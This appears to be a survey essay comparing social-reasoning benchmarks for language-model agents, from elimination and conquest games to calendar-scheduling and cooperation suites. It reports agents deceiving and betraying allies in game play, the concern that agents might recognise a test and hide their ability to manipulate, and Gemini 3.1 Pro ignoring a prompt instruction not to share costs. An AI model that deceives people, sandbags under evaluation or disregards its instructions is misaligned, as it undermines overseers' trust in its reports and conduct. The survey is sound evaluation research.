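A simplified version shows why timing matters. Suppose three players have two lives each, every shot hits, and everyone fires at once. A and B agree to shoot C. If they do and C shoots A, C is eliminated and A has one life left to B's two, so B wins the duel that follows. If C shoots B instead, A wins. A should therefore keep the agreement if it expects C to aim at B, but if it expects C to aim at A, it does better to shoot B straight away. That leaves all three players with one life and gives A some chance of winning.

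In this example, the best time for A to betray its ally depends on what A expects a third player to do, and COMPACT has its agents write down predictions of this kind. A player who spends its last shot on the common enemy is also helpless against its former ally. Since nobody else can see its ammunition, it has a strong reason to lie about how much it has left.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game based on the board game *Risk*, in which players fight over territory instead. Four players move troops around a map of four regions, and each has a secret objective to conquer two diagonally opposite regions. The first to do so wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border.

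There are only two diagonals, so at least two of the four players always want the same regions. A player's best partner is one with the other objective, since the two need different regions, so players who want the same regions have a reason to lie about it.

In each turn, a player can attack as often as it likes, and dice decide the result. It can also send troops to help an opponent, up to twice, and open one private negotiation of up to eight messages. The rules don't enforce deals. O'Neill and colleagues describe a game in which Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support for several more turns, and then betrayed it on turn 17 to win. In a jury game, Yellow would still have had to ask Blue and Green for their votes.

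The agents in these experiments ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. An ordinary agent won 22.2 per cent of its games. An agent that could not negotiate won 12.3 per cent, and one prompted to deal with only one opponent won 16.7 per cent. The drop to 16.7 per cent is only about nine games out of 162, so it may be due to chance. The drop to 12.3 per cent is good evidence that negotiation matters, but only one of the four agents lost the ability to negotiate. The other three could still make deals with each other, perhaps against it, so the experiment shows the disadvantage of being left out of negotiations rather than the value of negotiation in general.

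O'Neill and colleagues also compared the agents with people, which Murphy did not. Forty students and academic staff played 82 games, each against three agents, and won 41.5 per cent of them. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent and the average agent 22.0 per cent. People bargained harder, promising military support in about one deal in sixteen, compared with more than one in three for the average agent.

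People were significantly less reliable than only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't support the abstract's broader claim that they were significantly less reliable than the agents. People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements, while Gemini kept 77.7 per cent. The average agent kept 70.2 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and the figure for people. Yet Gemini's private reasoning showed that it sent a deceptive message in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the average agent. An agent can evidently win this game while keeping most of its agreements, if it chooses well which ones to break and when.

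Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in Agent Island, where a preview version came 14th with a skill of 1.13. GPT-5.2, which also played in *Cooperate to Compete*, came second. Gemini possibly did worse because it is better at planning attacks than at winning over a jury, but the prompts and opponents also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it means a high rating in one elimination game is weak evidence of skill in another.

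### Saturation and contamination

Murphy argues that Agent Island resists the two problems that make fixed question sets less useful over time: *saturation*, when the best models get nearly everything right, and *contamination*, when the questions leak into training data. There is no maximum score, because a new model can always beat the current leader, and there is no answer key to memorise.

The results so far support the claim about saturation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the top four in the Elimination Game in early 2025, both with and without extended reasoning. In Agent Island, it ranks 28th of 49 and wins 8 per cent of its games. The strongest model was also nearly twice as skilled as the runner-up, so the leaders showed no sign of having become equal in May 2026. Adding a new model is also cheap. In a funding proposal for an early five-player version, Murphy put the cost of a game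 between frontier models at about $0.67.

Murphy acknowledges that skill in the game could still level off, with the leading models taking turns winning, even if they kept improving in other ways. The game involves some luck, and players may try to eliminate anyone who looks too strong, so getting better may stop helping after a certain point. In one extract from the Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that it had to break with its closest ally because that ally was too strong to face in the final rounds.

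Contamination is a more serious concern than the argument suggests, because Murphy has published the logs of all 999 games. The logs include the private talks, the reasons for every vote and, for some models, the reasoning behind them. A company could train a model on these logs, deliberately or not. The model might then learn what persuades the models that usually sit on the jury, although it would not learn any answers.

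There is evidence that practice at one social game can raise a model's score without making it better at others. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games of Werewolves against itself and then write a strategy guide. With the guide in its prompt, the model won 67 per cent of its games as the Werewolves against GPT-5-mini without the guide, up from 37 per cent. Guides that drew on several different games gave no clear improvement on average. If training on the logs worked the same way, a model could rise in the Agent Island ranking without becoming more persuasive elsewhere. The advantage would probably shrink as new models with different voting preferences joined the juries.

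A ranking can also avoid saturation and contamination without measuring what researchers want to know. The models in Agent Island get no reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might behave differently if something were at stake. The Murphy proposal adds that agents might realise they are being tested and hide their ability to manipulate others. It also points out that the rules are rigid, while agents outside a game would have many more options.

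According to the proposal, the game could also fail to separate what a model can do from what it is willing to do. A model that could manipulate the jury but chooses not to may get the same low rating as one that can't. O'Neill and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in their conquest game, where the same models' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent when the prompt told agents to deceive their opponents where necessary. Some of the gain may have come from suggesting a tactic the agents had not thought of. But if the rest came from permission to lie, the original win rate understated what the models could do.

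## What do scheduling games test?

In a scheduling game, the players have to agree on a time or a place. Unlike in an elimination game, they can all do well together. Any agreement is better for everyone than none, but each player prefers a different one.

The two-player version is an old textbook game with a dated name, the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the ballet and the other prefers football. These are the payoffs that Affonso used:

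| | Ballet | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Ballet** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both ways of meeting are Nash equilibria, since a player who expects the other to be at the football gets 7 by going there too and 0 by going elsewhere. The players have to decide who gives way. If they can't talk, there is also an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 10/17. They miss each other 52 per cent of the time and earn about 4.1 each on average, less than either would get by giving in.

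Over many evenings they can take turns, which gives each of them 8.5 on average. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) discusses a similar game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players want to avoid each other and one destination is better than the other. Taking turns is efficient and fair in that game too.

People who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly tend to take turns, but *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, even when the researchers changed the prompt and the payoffs. If both players do this, they score zero in every round.

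Somewhat later models varied a lot. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose the same option nearly every time by the end of a repeated game, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B agents mostly did not. This measure counts only whether the two choices match, so a pair gets a perfect score even if one player always gives way and the other always gets its favourite.

Letting agents talk may help less than one would expect. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages consistently helped agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but Llama 4 Maverick's coordination in the Battle of the Sexes declined slightly over the rounds when it could send messages. The researchers ran fewer games of this type to save money, so the decline may be due to chance. Still, messages can easily fail to produce agreement in this game, since both players may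 announce their own favourite and then both switch to the other's.

### Three players and three days

Shoresh and colleagues describe COMPACT's Scheduler as a Battle of the Sexes for more players. (The Concordia Contest has a similar scenario, Pub Coordination.) The players' preferences form a *circulant matrix*, a table in which each row repeats the one above, shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. The invented example used earlier to explain parallel games, in which three players must agree on a day, can be arranged in this way:

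| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every column adds up to 6, so no day is better than another for the group as a whole.

Every agreement is an equilibrium. If A and C choose Monday, B gets 1 by joining them and 0 by doing anything else. But with three players, a deadlock can be an equilibrium too. If each player picks its own favourite, they pick three different days, and no player can produce an agreement by switching alone. Two of them would have to switch to the third player's day at the same time, whereas in the two-player game either player could end the deadlock by giving way.

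Without communication, the three players would rarely pick the same day. In one equilibrium, each player picks its favourite day half the time, its second choice a third of the time and its last choice a sixth of the time. All three then pick the same day only once in twelve attempts on average, and each earns an average of one sixth of a point. Agreeing on any day would give them an average of 2 points each.

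Voting does not settle the matter either, because the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two players prefer Monday to Tuesday, two prefer Tuesday to Wednesday, and two prefer Wednesday to Monday. If they vote on Monday against Tuesday and then on the winner against Wednesday, the result is Wednesday, which is C's favourite. A different order would give a different result, so an agent can win by controlling the order of the votes.

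COMPACT's players talk in pairs, so A and C could choose Monday between themselves and leave B to accept or reject it. B can respond by offering C Wednesday, which is worth 3 to C instead of 2. Such counter-offers can continue endlessly, as in the three-player majority game, but here a player left out of a deal can still block it by giving up its own last point.

If the players have several meetings to arrange, they can take turns. Using each day once gives every player 6 points over three meetings, while choosing Monday every time gives A 9, B 3 and C 6. The totals are equal only if the players use the three days equally often. If a match ends at the first agreement, the players can't take turns, and one of them has to accept its worst day.

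Taking turns also requires less trust than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the last meeting is C's turn and everyone knows it is the last. A would still lose a point by refusing to come on Wednesday, so knowing which meeting is last doesn't make the arrangement break down, either then or earlier.

All the agreements are equally good for the group and the players start from equivalent positions, so the game isolates a narrow set of skills. An agent has to help the group settle on one day, convince the others that it will stick to its choice, and recognise when to compromise. An agent gets its favourite day if it convinces the others that it will never switch, but if two agents do this, the group gets nothing. Qwen3-235B has the highest rating in this game, ahead of GPT-5, the overall leader.

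Shoresh and colleagues measure an agent's assertiveness in Scheduler by the value of each proposal to the agent, as a share of its best option. A scores 1 for proposing Monday and a third for proposing Wednesday. The measure can't distinguish an agent that insists on Monday from one that proposes Monday because the other two have already agreed to it.

### Booking a meeting for someone else

A player in Scheduler has preferences but no calendar. A real assistant would have to work around existing appointments, some of which it could move with some inconvenience, and its user might want to keep those appointments private.

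In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an assistant manages a user's calendar, and another agent asks for a meeting at a time when the user is busy. The two agents have up to ten rounds to find a different time. At least three slots are free for both sides, but the other agent's preferences are the reverse of the user's. The assistant scores 1 for getting the user's best available slot and 0 for the worst.

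The four models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They nearly always booked the meeting, but their average score was below 0.5, which means the other side usually got the better deal. Telling the assistant to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

This may overstate the problem for some models. Microsoft also reports that Gemini 3 Flash both followed a careful process and scored at least 0.5 in 90 per cent of calendar tasks. If both figures describe the same runs, its average score must have been at least 0.45.

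### CalBench

In CalBench, assistants with private calendars schedule meetings together. The benchmark removes most of the conflict of interest and scores the agents on the penalty the group incurs from the schedule. In each game, five agents have calendars of 16 slots, partly filled with errands that carry a penalty if moved. Five meetings arrive one after another, each involving three of the agents.

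For each meeting, the participants exchange private messages for up to 15 turns. They can also write to uninvited agents, who may then move things in their own calendars. Finally, each participant submits a slot without seeing what the others submit. The meeting goes ahead only if all three submit the same slot.

Computer scientists call this kind of task *distributed constraint optimisation*. Each agent controls some of the choices, in this case where events go in its own calendar. Constraints link those choices, since participants must meet at the same time and no slot can hold two events. The agents look for the combination that satisfies all the constraints with the lowest total penalty, but no agent can see the whole problem.

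Take one meeting with three possible slots, where the invented numbers are what each participant would lose by clearing that slot:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **B** | 900 | 3 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| **Total** | 900 | 6 | 45 |

Slot 2 is the best choice, although nobody is free then. Two of the three participants are free in slot 1, but it would be very bad for B. Agents that ask each other only about their availability will miss that slot 2 is better.

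Scheduling meetings in sequence makes the task harder, because the best slot for the first meeting may be the only good one for the fourth. Moving a meeting already in the calendars also requires everyone attending to agree.

CalBench builds each task around a hidden solution, so it is always possible to schedule every meeting. A conventional solver that sees all the calendars calculates the lowest possible cost, and the main score is the *excess cost*, the difference between the agents' cost and that minimum. A few games have a negative excess cost, probably because an unbooked meeting displaces nothing. Excess cost therefore means little without the share of meetings that the agents booked.

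### How the models compared with simple programs

The designers also ran four programs that use no language model and exchange only fixed types of message:

- In IMAP, one participant asks the others for their cost in every slot, adds up the answers and picks the cheapest slot, as in the table above.
- In SD, one participant proposes a slot, the others answer yes or no, and it moves on to another slot until everyone says yes.
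- In DSM-Welfare, one participant offers up to 12 slots at a time, and the others score how well each would suit them from 0 to 11.
- DSM-Private works in the same way, but offers at most two slots at a time.

The seven language models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each played 72 games, half with uniform costs and half with varied costs, where moving one errand might cost 1 and another 1,000. The table shows the average excess cost in the varied-cost games for three of the models and all four programs.

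| Agents | What they tell each other | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Free text, often with exact costs | 12.83 |
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 20.28 |
| DSM-Welfare | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 167.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Free text | 624.39 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Free text, with costs described vaguely | 1,159.17 |
| DSM-Private | Scores for up to 2 slots at a time | 2,495.31 |
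| SD | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 4,558.31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than IMAP, which always finds the least disruptive way to fit the current meeting around errands. One possible reason is that IMAP never moves a meeting it has already booked, while a language-model agent can request such a move. Even the weakest model did much better than SD, which booked nearly every meeting without accounting for the disruption.

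A few games with very high costs can dominate these averages. In one varied game, GPT-5.4 Mini's agents had a cost of 4,200 when 6 was possible. Each model played 36 such games, and this one accounts for about a tenth of GPT-5.4 Mini's average.

Sending more messages did not produce better schedules. GPT-5.4 Mini sent about 12 messages per meeting in the varied games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent about 13. Being more assertive in general did not help either, as the next table shows. The table's percentages come from matching phrases such as "works for me" and "not ideal", so they measure tone only roughly.

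| Model | Errands costing 100 or more that its agents moved | Messages that agree (%) | Messages that push back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 16.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 25 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 9.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 102 | 33.7 | 21.7 |

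CalBench attributes the difference to how the agents described their costs. Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave exact figures, so the others knew which requests were reasonable. GPT-5.4 Mini called every move "difficult", whether it cost 1 or 1,000, and then agreed to it. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick had fairness scores close to zero because their schedules often put most of the disruption on one participant.

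But the prompt told the agents not to share their costs and to describe difficulty only in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent 712 of the 797 messages that broke this rule by giving a number. So the best result in the benchmark came partly from ignoring an instruction, and the designers blame the worst result on vagueness that the prompt required.

That only partly explains GPT-5.4 Mini's behavior, since an agent always has access to its own costs and can refuse to move an expensive errand. Claude Sonnet 4.6's messages were similarly vague, but it distinguished large costs from small ones in its private reasoning and moved far fewer expensive errands.

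### Coordination and disclosure

An agent arranging a meeting can reveal private information about when its user is free and what its user is doing.

CalBench's designers measure the first kind by tracking what each agent could infer about another's calendar. For every slot, the observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the other agent could make it. Each message then moves this belief:

new belief = (1 − *α*) × old belief + *α* × *e*

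Here *e* is what the message suggests, from 0 for "impossible" to 1 for "possible", and *α* is how strongly. A plain statement that a slot is possible has *e* = 1 and *α* = 1, so the belief rises to 1. Proposing a slot in SD is weaker evidence, with *e* = 0.85 and *α* = 0.7, so the belief rises to 0.745. The privacy loss depends on how far the beliefs have moved by the end of the round.

By this measure, IMAP's privacy loss was 4.25 in the uniform games, and DSM-Private's was about 0.47. Disclosing less gave DSM-Private a much higher excess cost, and it failed to book about 7 per cent of meetings in the varied games. But DSM-Welfare lost more privacy than IMAP, at about 5, and still produced higher-cost schedules, so what agents disclose matters as well as how much. Among the language models, sharing exact costs was associated with lower-cost schedules and greater privacy loss, and no model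 did well on both cost and privacy.

Leakage figures are less certain for language models, because they depend on a judgement about what an English sentence reveals. In a separate set of 90 games with mixed teams, the designers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the messages and estimate what the recipients could have learned. Its estimates put accurate leakage at about two and a half times what the agents reported, but only 59 per cent of the changes in belief it recorded were towards the true calendar.

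Much of the leakage concerned agents outside the conversation. Nearly 19 per cent of messages told one agent about another's availability, for example that "Agent 0 is free at slots 8 and 14". When agents talk in pairs, this saves asking Agent 0 again, but Agent 0 may not have agreed to have it passed on.

An example of the second kind of disclosure shows why the trade-off is hard to avoid. In a separate test, one agent repeatedly pressed the others for details of their conflicts. A Gemini 3 Flash agent replied that slot 12 was "a bankruptcy filing preparation with my lawyer Thomas" and quite important. The others needed to know that slot 12 was a serious conflict, or they might have chosen it, but they didn't need to know the reason. Giving a number would have been enough, but the prompt had ruled out numbers, so the agent had to sound convincing in some other way.

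The designers found only 22 such leaks in 13,843 messages from three models, and none came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least one of the 22 is a false alarm, because the agent had written that it was not allowed to share details of private meetings. Unlike agents in SocialGym's hidden-role games, which keep secrets in order to win, an assistant in CalBench keeps them for its user and may make the schedule worse by doing so.

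*PAC-BENCH*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, also found that privacy constraints made agents work together substantially less well, partly because the agents described things too abstractly, much as GPT-5.4 Mini did with its costs.

### What a failure means

Agents in Scheduler pursue their own preferences, so a failed match may result from a sensible strategy. Suppose B can accept Monday for 1 point or hold out for Tuesday, which is worth 3. Holding out earns B more on average if the others give way more than a third of the time. If they give way half the time, B averages 1.5 points and half its matches end with nothing. An observer who saw only the failures would think B was bad at compromise, when it was bargaining fairly well for itself and leaving the group worse off.

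In CalBench nobody benefits when a meeting fails, so a failure is nearly always a mistake. In 37 meetings, the agents seemed to have agreed but then submitted different slots. GPT-5.4 Mini was responsible for 21 of these, often after discussing several slots without confirming one. In another 74 cases, an agent moved an existing meeting without arranging the change with the other attendees. Qwen3.6 Plus did this most often.

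Other failures had little to do with social skill. Some of Llama 4 Maverick's answers ended before reaching the decision. When the designers made some appointments immovable, Maverick booked only about 78 per cent of meetings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro booked all of them in uniform games and 97 per cent in varied ones. An agent planning its day alone would also need to keep track of which appointments can move.

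CalBench assumes that agents report their costs honestly, and in its main experiment all five agents run on the same model. Assistants working for different people might exaggerate, since an agent that reports a high cost for every slot can get the others to move their errands instead. The method behind the two DSM programs is meant to discourage this with a points system. A participant gives up no points for saying that a slot suits it perfectly, but 10 for saying that a slot is barely acceptable. CalBench has no such penalty, and no opponent that would take advantage of the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's openness about its costs works well there, but in a negotiation like Microsoft's it would show the other side exactly which slots to ask for.

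## Does the score reward winning or joint gain?

CalBench scores its agents on the total cost to the group, so no agent can do well by making another worse off. Most suites instead score each player separately and rank the players. Ranking can change a player's best strategy even when the rules of the game stay the same.

Suppose player A proposes to keep 60 of 100 tokens and give player B the other 40. If B refuses, neither gets anything.

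| B's answer | A gets | B gets | Who got more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60 | 40 | A |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | Neither |

If B wants tokens, it should accept, since 40 is better than nothing. If B only wants to avoid ranking below A, it should refuse, because accepting would put it behind A and refusing would leave them tied. B's *absolute payoff* is the number of tokens it gets, and its *relative payoff* is how that number compares with A's.

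Ranking players by comparison makes any two-player game zero-sum, however much the players could gain together. Each comparison is either a draw or a win for one player and a loss for the other, so one can do better only if the other does worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as draws, so players who both defect rank no lower than if they had both cooperated.

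The strategy tit-for-tat shows how much the scoring rule matters. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so it can never outscore its partner in a match. Yet it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, because Axelrod ranked the programs by total points rather than by matches won.

With three or more players, two allies can still help each other up the ranking, but only by overtaking somebody else.

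### Bargaining and bribes in SocialGym

SocialGym's ratings have this problem because they include the prisoner's dilemma. SocialGym leaves four games of cooperation and coordination out of the ratings, but still reports how often each model outscored the others in them.

In the standard version of Stag Hunt, one of the four games, each player chooses between hunting a stag, which is worth the most but needs everyone's help, and hunting a hare alone, which is worth less but is safe. If all four players hunt the stag, they get equal scores and nobody outscores anyone else. A player can only outscore another by hunting a hare while the other hunts the stag. GPT-5-mini's win rate of 67.9 per cent, the highest of the ten models, is therefore not evidence that it cooperates well. He et al. note that these rates don't show how often a group succeeded together.

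In Bargaining, two players take turns over ten rounds proposing how to split ten tokens, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything that round. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of the offers that gave it fewer than five tokens, while GPT-4o rejected 78 per cent of such offers. GPT-4o won 76 per cent of its matches and GPT-5-mini won 56 per cent. Across all ten models, those that accepted more low offers tended to win less often, but the correlation was moderate (−0.57) and could be due to chance with so few models.

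He and colleagues treat GPT-5-mini's choices as a failure to serve the game's goal, because the player with more tokens wins. But an agent bargaining for someone who wants tokens would be right to take four instead of none. Even when only the ranking matters, accepting a low offer isn't always a mistake, since a player that is four tokens ahead can accept a 4–6 split and still lead by two. Refusing can also make sense for a player that cares only about its own tokens, because the other player may then offer more in later rounds. The acceptance rates alone therefore don't show whether a model was trying to win or to collect tokens.

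Sheriff of Nottingham has the same conflict between gold and rank. In each round, three merchants each pack a bag with honest goods or contraband, and may offer the Sheriff a bribe to let it pass. Merchants carried contraband in 85 per cent of bags with a bribe and 29 per cent of bags without one. Yet as Sheriffs, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o inspected bags with a bribe less often than bags without one. GPT-5-mini inspected 20 per cent of bags with a bribe and 36 per cent of the others, while GPT-4o inspected 29 per cent and 69 per cent.

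The Sheriff earned slightly more gold on average by taking the bribe (3.96) than by inspecting (3.16). But a smuggler whose bag passes gains about 5 gold relative to the Sheriff. With four players, the effect on rank is a little less clear, because taking the bribe also gains the Sheriff about 0.8 gold relative to each of the two merchants outside the deal.

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the lowest-rated overall, came first in this game. As a merchant, it smuggled in only 2 per cent of its bags. As Sheriff, it inspected 84 per cent of bags with a bribe and 79 per cent of those without. A Sheriff that inspects most bags regardless of bribes is hardly responding to its opponents' behaviour, so the model's rank may come from a fixed habit that happens to suit the scoring.

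### Changing what the game rewards

Researchers can reduce this problem by also comparing an agent with others that played in its place, as COMPACT does with its parallel games. They can change the points too.

An early example is *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues. In ordinary *Diplomacy*, players fight over supply centres until somebody controls enough of them to win. Each centre can support one military unit. *Welfare Diplomacy* regularly gives each player a welfare point for every supply centre that it isn't using to support a unit. The game ends after a set number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can. If everyone disarms, everyone earns more, but a disarmed country is easier to attack. Agents built on the language models of the time achieved high total welfare, but other players could exploit them.

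### The Concordia Contest

The organisers of the 2024 contest wanted to reward agents for finding joint gains in unfamiliar situations with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Each agent plays a character in a simulated scene and describes in ordinary language what it wants to do, and a component of the simulation called the Game Master decides what happens. A language model converts the outcome into a score, so the scores depend partly on a model's judgement, unlike those in SocialGym.

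The organisers varied the situation and the partners separately. The *substrate* is the setting and its rules. The *background population* consists of co-players that the organisers wrote, using common human patterns such as naive generosity, stubbornness, and cooperating only with those who cooperate. They combined the two in two kinds of scenario:

- In a *resident* scenario, copies of the submitted agent are the majority and background players are the minority. If the background players are uncooperative, the copies have to keep cooperating with each other without letting the minority exploit them.
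- In a *visitor* scenario, background players are the majority, and the submitted agent has to recognise how they cooperate and fit in. Suppose, for example, that the workers in a factory strike only when their organiser tells them to. A visitor that strikes a day early loses its wages for nothing.

Under the paper's proposed protocol, researchers classify strategies as cooperative or uncooperative and base an agent's score on the share of all players in the scenario who play cooperatively. An agent can't raise this share by exploiting a partner, because exploitation counts as uncooperative.

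The contest itself instead scored agents on how much they earned for themselves. The organisers argue that this still measures cooperation, because they designed the scenarios so that an agent has to cooperate skilfully to earn much. But some scenarios include uncooperative co-players or opportunities to exploit irrational ones, and in those a ruthless agent might earn more than a cooperative one.

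At least one team treated the contest as zero-sum and built an agent to manipulate opponents by repeating their stated plans with changes. Two other teams designed agents to detect and cooperate with copies of themselves, which could help in resident scenarios. Those two agents finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, including a baseline agent.

The organisers converted earnings into Elo ratings because payoffs in different scenarios weren't on the same scale. In the main round, each agent played with the organisers' background players, and the ratings compared how well different agents did in the same scenarios. An agent therefore wasn't penalised if its partners earned more than it did, which avoids the flaw in the comparison between A and B.

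Every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Teams competed only on the *scaffold*, the code and prompts around the model, which could store memories, do calculations or have the model analyse the situation before acting. Teams with more money therefore couldn't use a better model, and differences in results came from the scaffolds. However, the results cover only one small model from 2024.

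The organisers tested whether the agents could generalise by publishing some scenarios for practice and keeping 14 others for the final test, which had different times, places, co-players and numbers of players. Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, probably because they had tuned the agents to those scenarios.

### The five settings and their results

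Before the contest, the organisers tagged each setting with the skills that they expected it to require.

| Setting | What the players do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different preferences choose a pub, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
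| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy influential villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play a series of small games | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions |

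Reality Show's rules, as described, don't involve voting anyone out, although its name suggests an elimination game modelled on *Survivor*. Its small games are the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. All the contestants can do well if they cooperate, so Reality Show is closer to SocialGym's matrix games, with conversation added, than to Agent Island.

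The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and close to 0.9 in one, but agents did poorly in most scenarios. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Discouraging antisocial behaviour, which the paper also calls norm enforcement, means recognising and punishing players who don't cooperate. Only Labor Collective Action and Reality Show have this tag. In Labor Collective Action, a worker who stays at work during a strike keeps earning and still benefits if the boss raises wages. The strikers need a way to discourage this, or too few workers will strike.

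The results don't isolate each skill well. Every setting except Haggling is tagged with persuasion, so the low scores for persuasion largely reflect a comparison between Haggling and everything else. The paper also describes some agents as moderately successful at negotiation, even though negotiation is one of the skills associated with lower scores.

One Haggling match suggests that an agreement isn't always a good result. An agent selling bruised apples told the buyer it had paid two coins for each, then offered them at one and a half, and later at one and a quarter. If the seller was telling the truth about what it had paid, it sold the apples at a loss. A language model that summarised the match still praised the seller's flexibility and its "pragmatic agreement".

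Only five of the 25 agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". In a statistical model of the agents' abilities, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The five best agents and the baseline then played each other. MegaMind, which chose among several personalities to counter its opponents, had come first in the main round but now had the lowest Elo rating, below the baseline. Three voting-based ranking methods put it fourth. The winner had come fourth in the main round, and its designer described it as looking for common ground with other agents while still considering its own expected profit. Doing well with the organisers' background players was evidently a poor predictor of doing well with other strong entries.

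### What CoopEval adds

The Concordia organisers chose settings where cooperation should benefit players. *CoopEval* starts with games where players gain by defecting, then adds rules that could make cooperation worthwhile. The players and basic games stay the same, so the researchers can compare the rules.

Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. If both name $5, both get $5, but a player who names $4 while the other names $5 gets $6. The same reason to undercut applies at each lower price until both name $2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first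 invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing.

The paper's abstract mentions these four social dilemmas, but one of the researchers, Tewolde, refers to five games in a later post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. The fifth is almost certainly Stag Hunt, which the paper includes as a baseline. Stag Hunt isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense, because a player who expects everyone else to hunt the stag does best by joining them. The average scores below cover only the four dilemmas.

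To combine games with different payoffs, the researchers use a normalised score:

score = (payoff − payoff if everyone defects) / (payoff if everyone cooperates − payoff if everyone defects)

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get a payoff of 2 each, which is a score of 1, and two defectors get 1 each, which is a score of 0. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3, a score of 2, and the cooperator gets 0, a score of −1. Their average score is 0.5 because the pair has captured half of the possible joint gain.

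The average score doesn't show how players divide the gain, so an average near 1 doesn't guarantee that everyone benefited. In the Trust Game, if one player keeps all 20, that player scores 2.67 and the investor scores −0.67. Their average is 1, the same as if they had shared.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. When they played each game once with no added rules, their average score was only 0.072. All but GPT-4o defected nearly every time, whether or not they used extended reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about 20 per cent of cases. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, which may partly explain why they saw less cooperation than Affonso did from some Claude models.

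The added rules, which the researchers call *mechanisms*, are of four kinds. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each can make cooperation worthwhile:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds, so they can punish a defection later.
- *Reputation.* Players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record, so a defection can put off future partners. A second version also shows what those earlier partners had done with others.
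- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate, and defects if only one does. A player then never does worse by delegating than by defecting.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 1.5 points, each of them ends with 1.5, and cooperation pays more whatever the other player does.

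Before a game that uses a mediator or a contract, each model proposes one and the models vote on which to use. The table shows the average score under each mechanism.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.321 | Not calculated |
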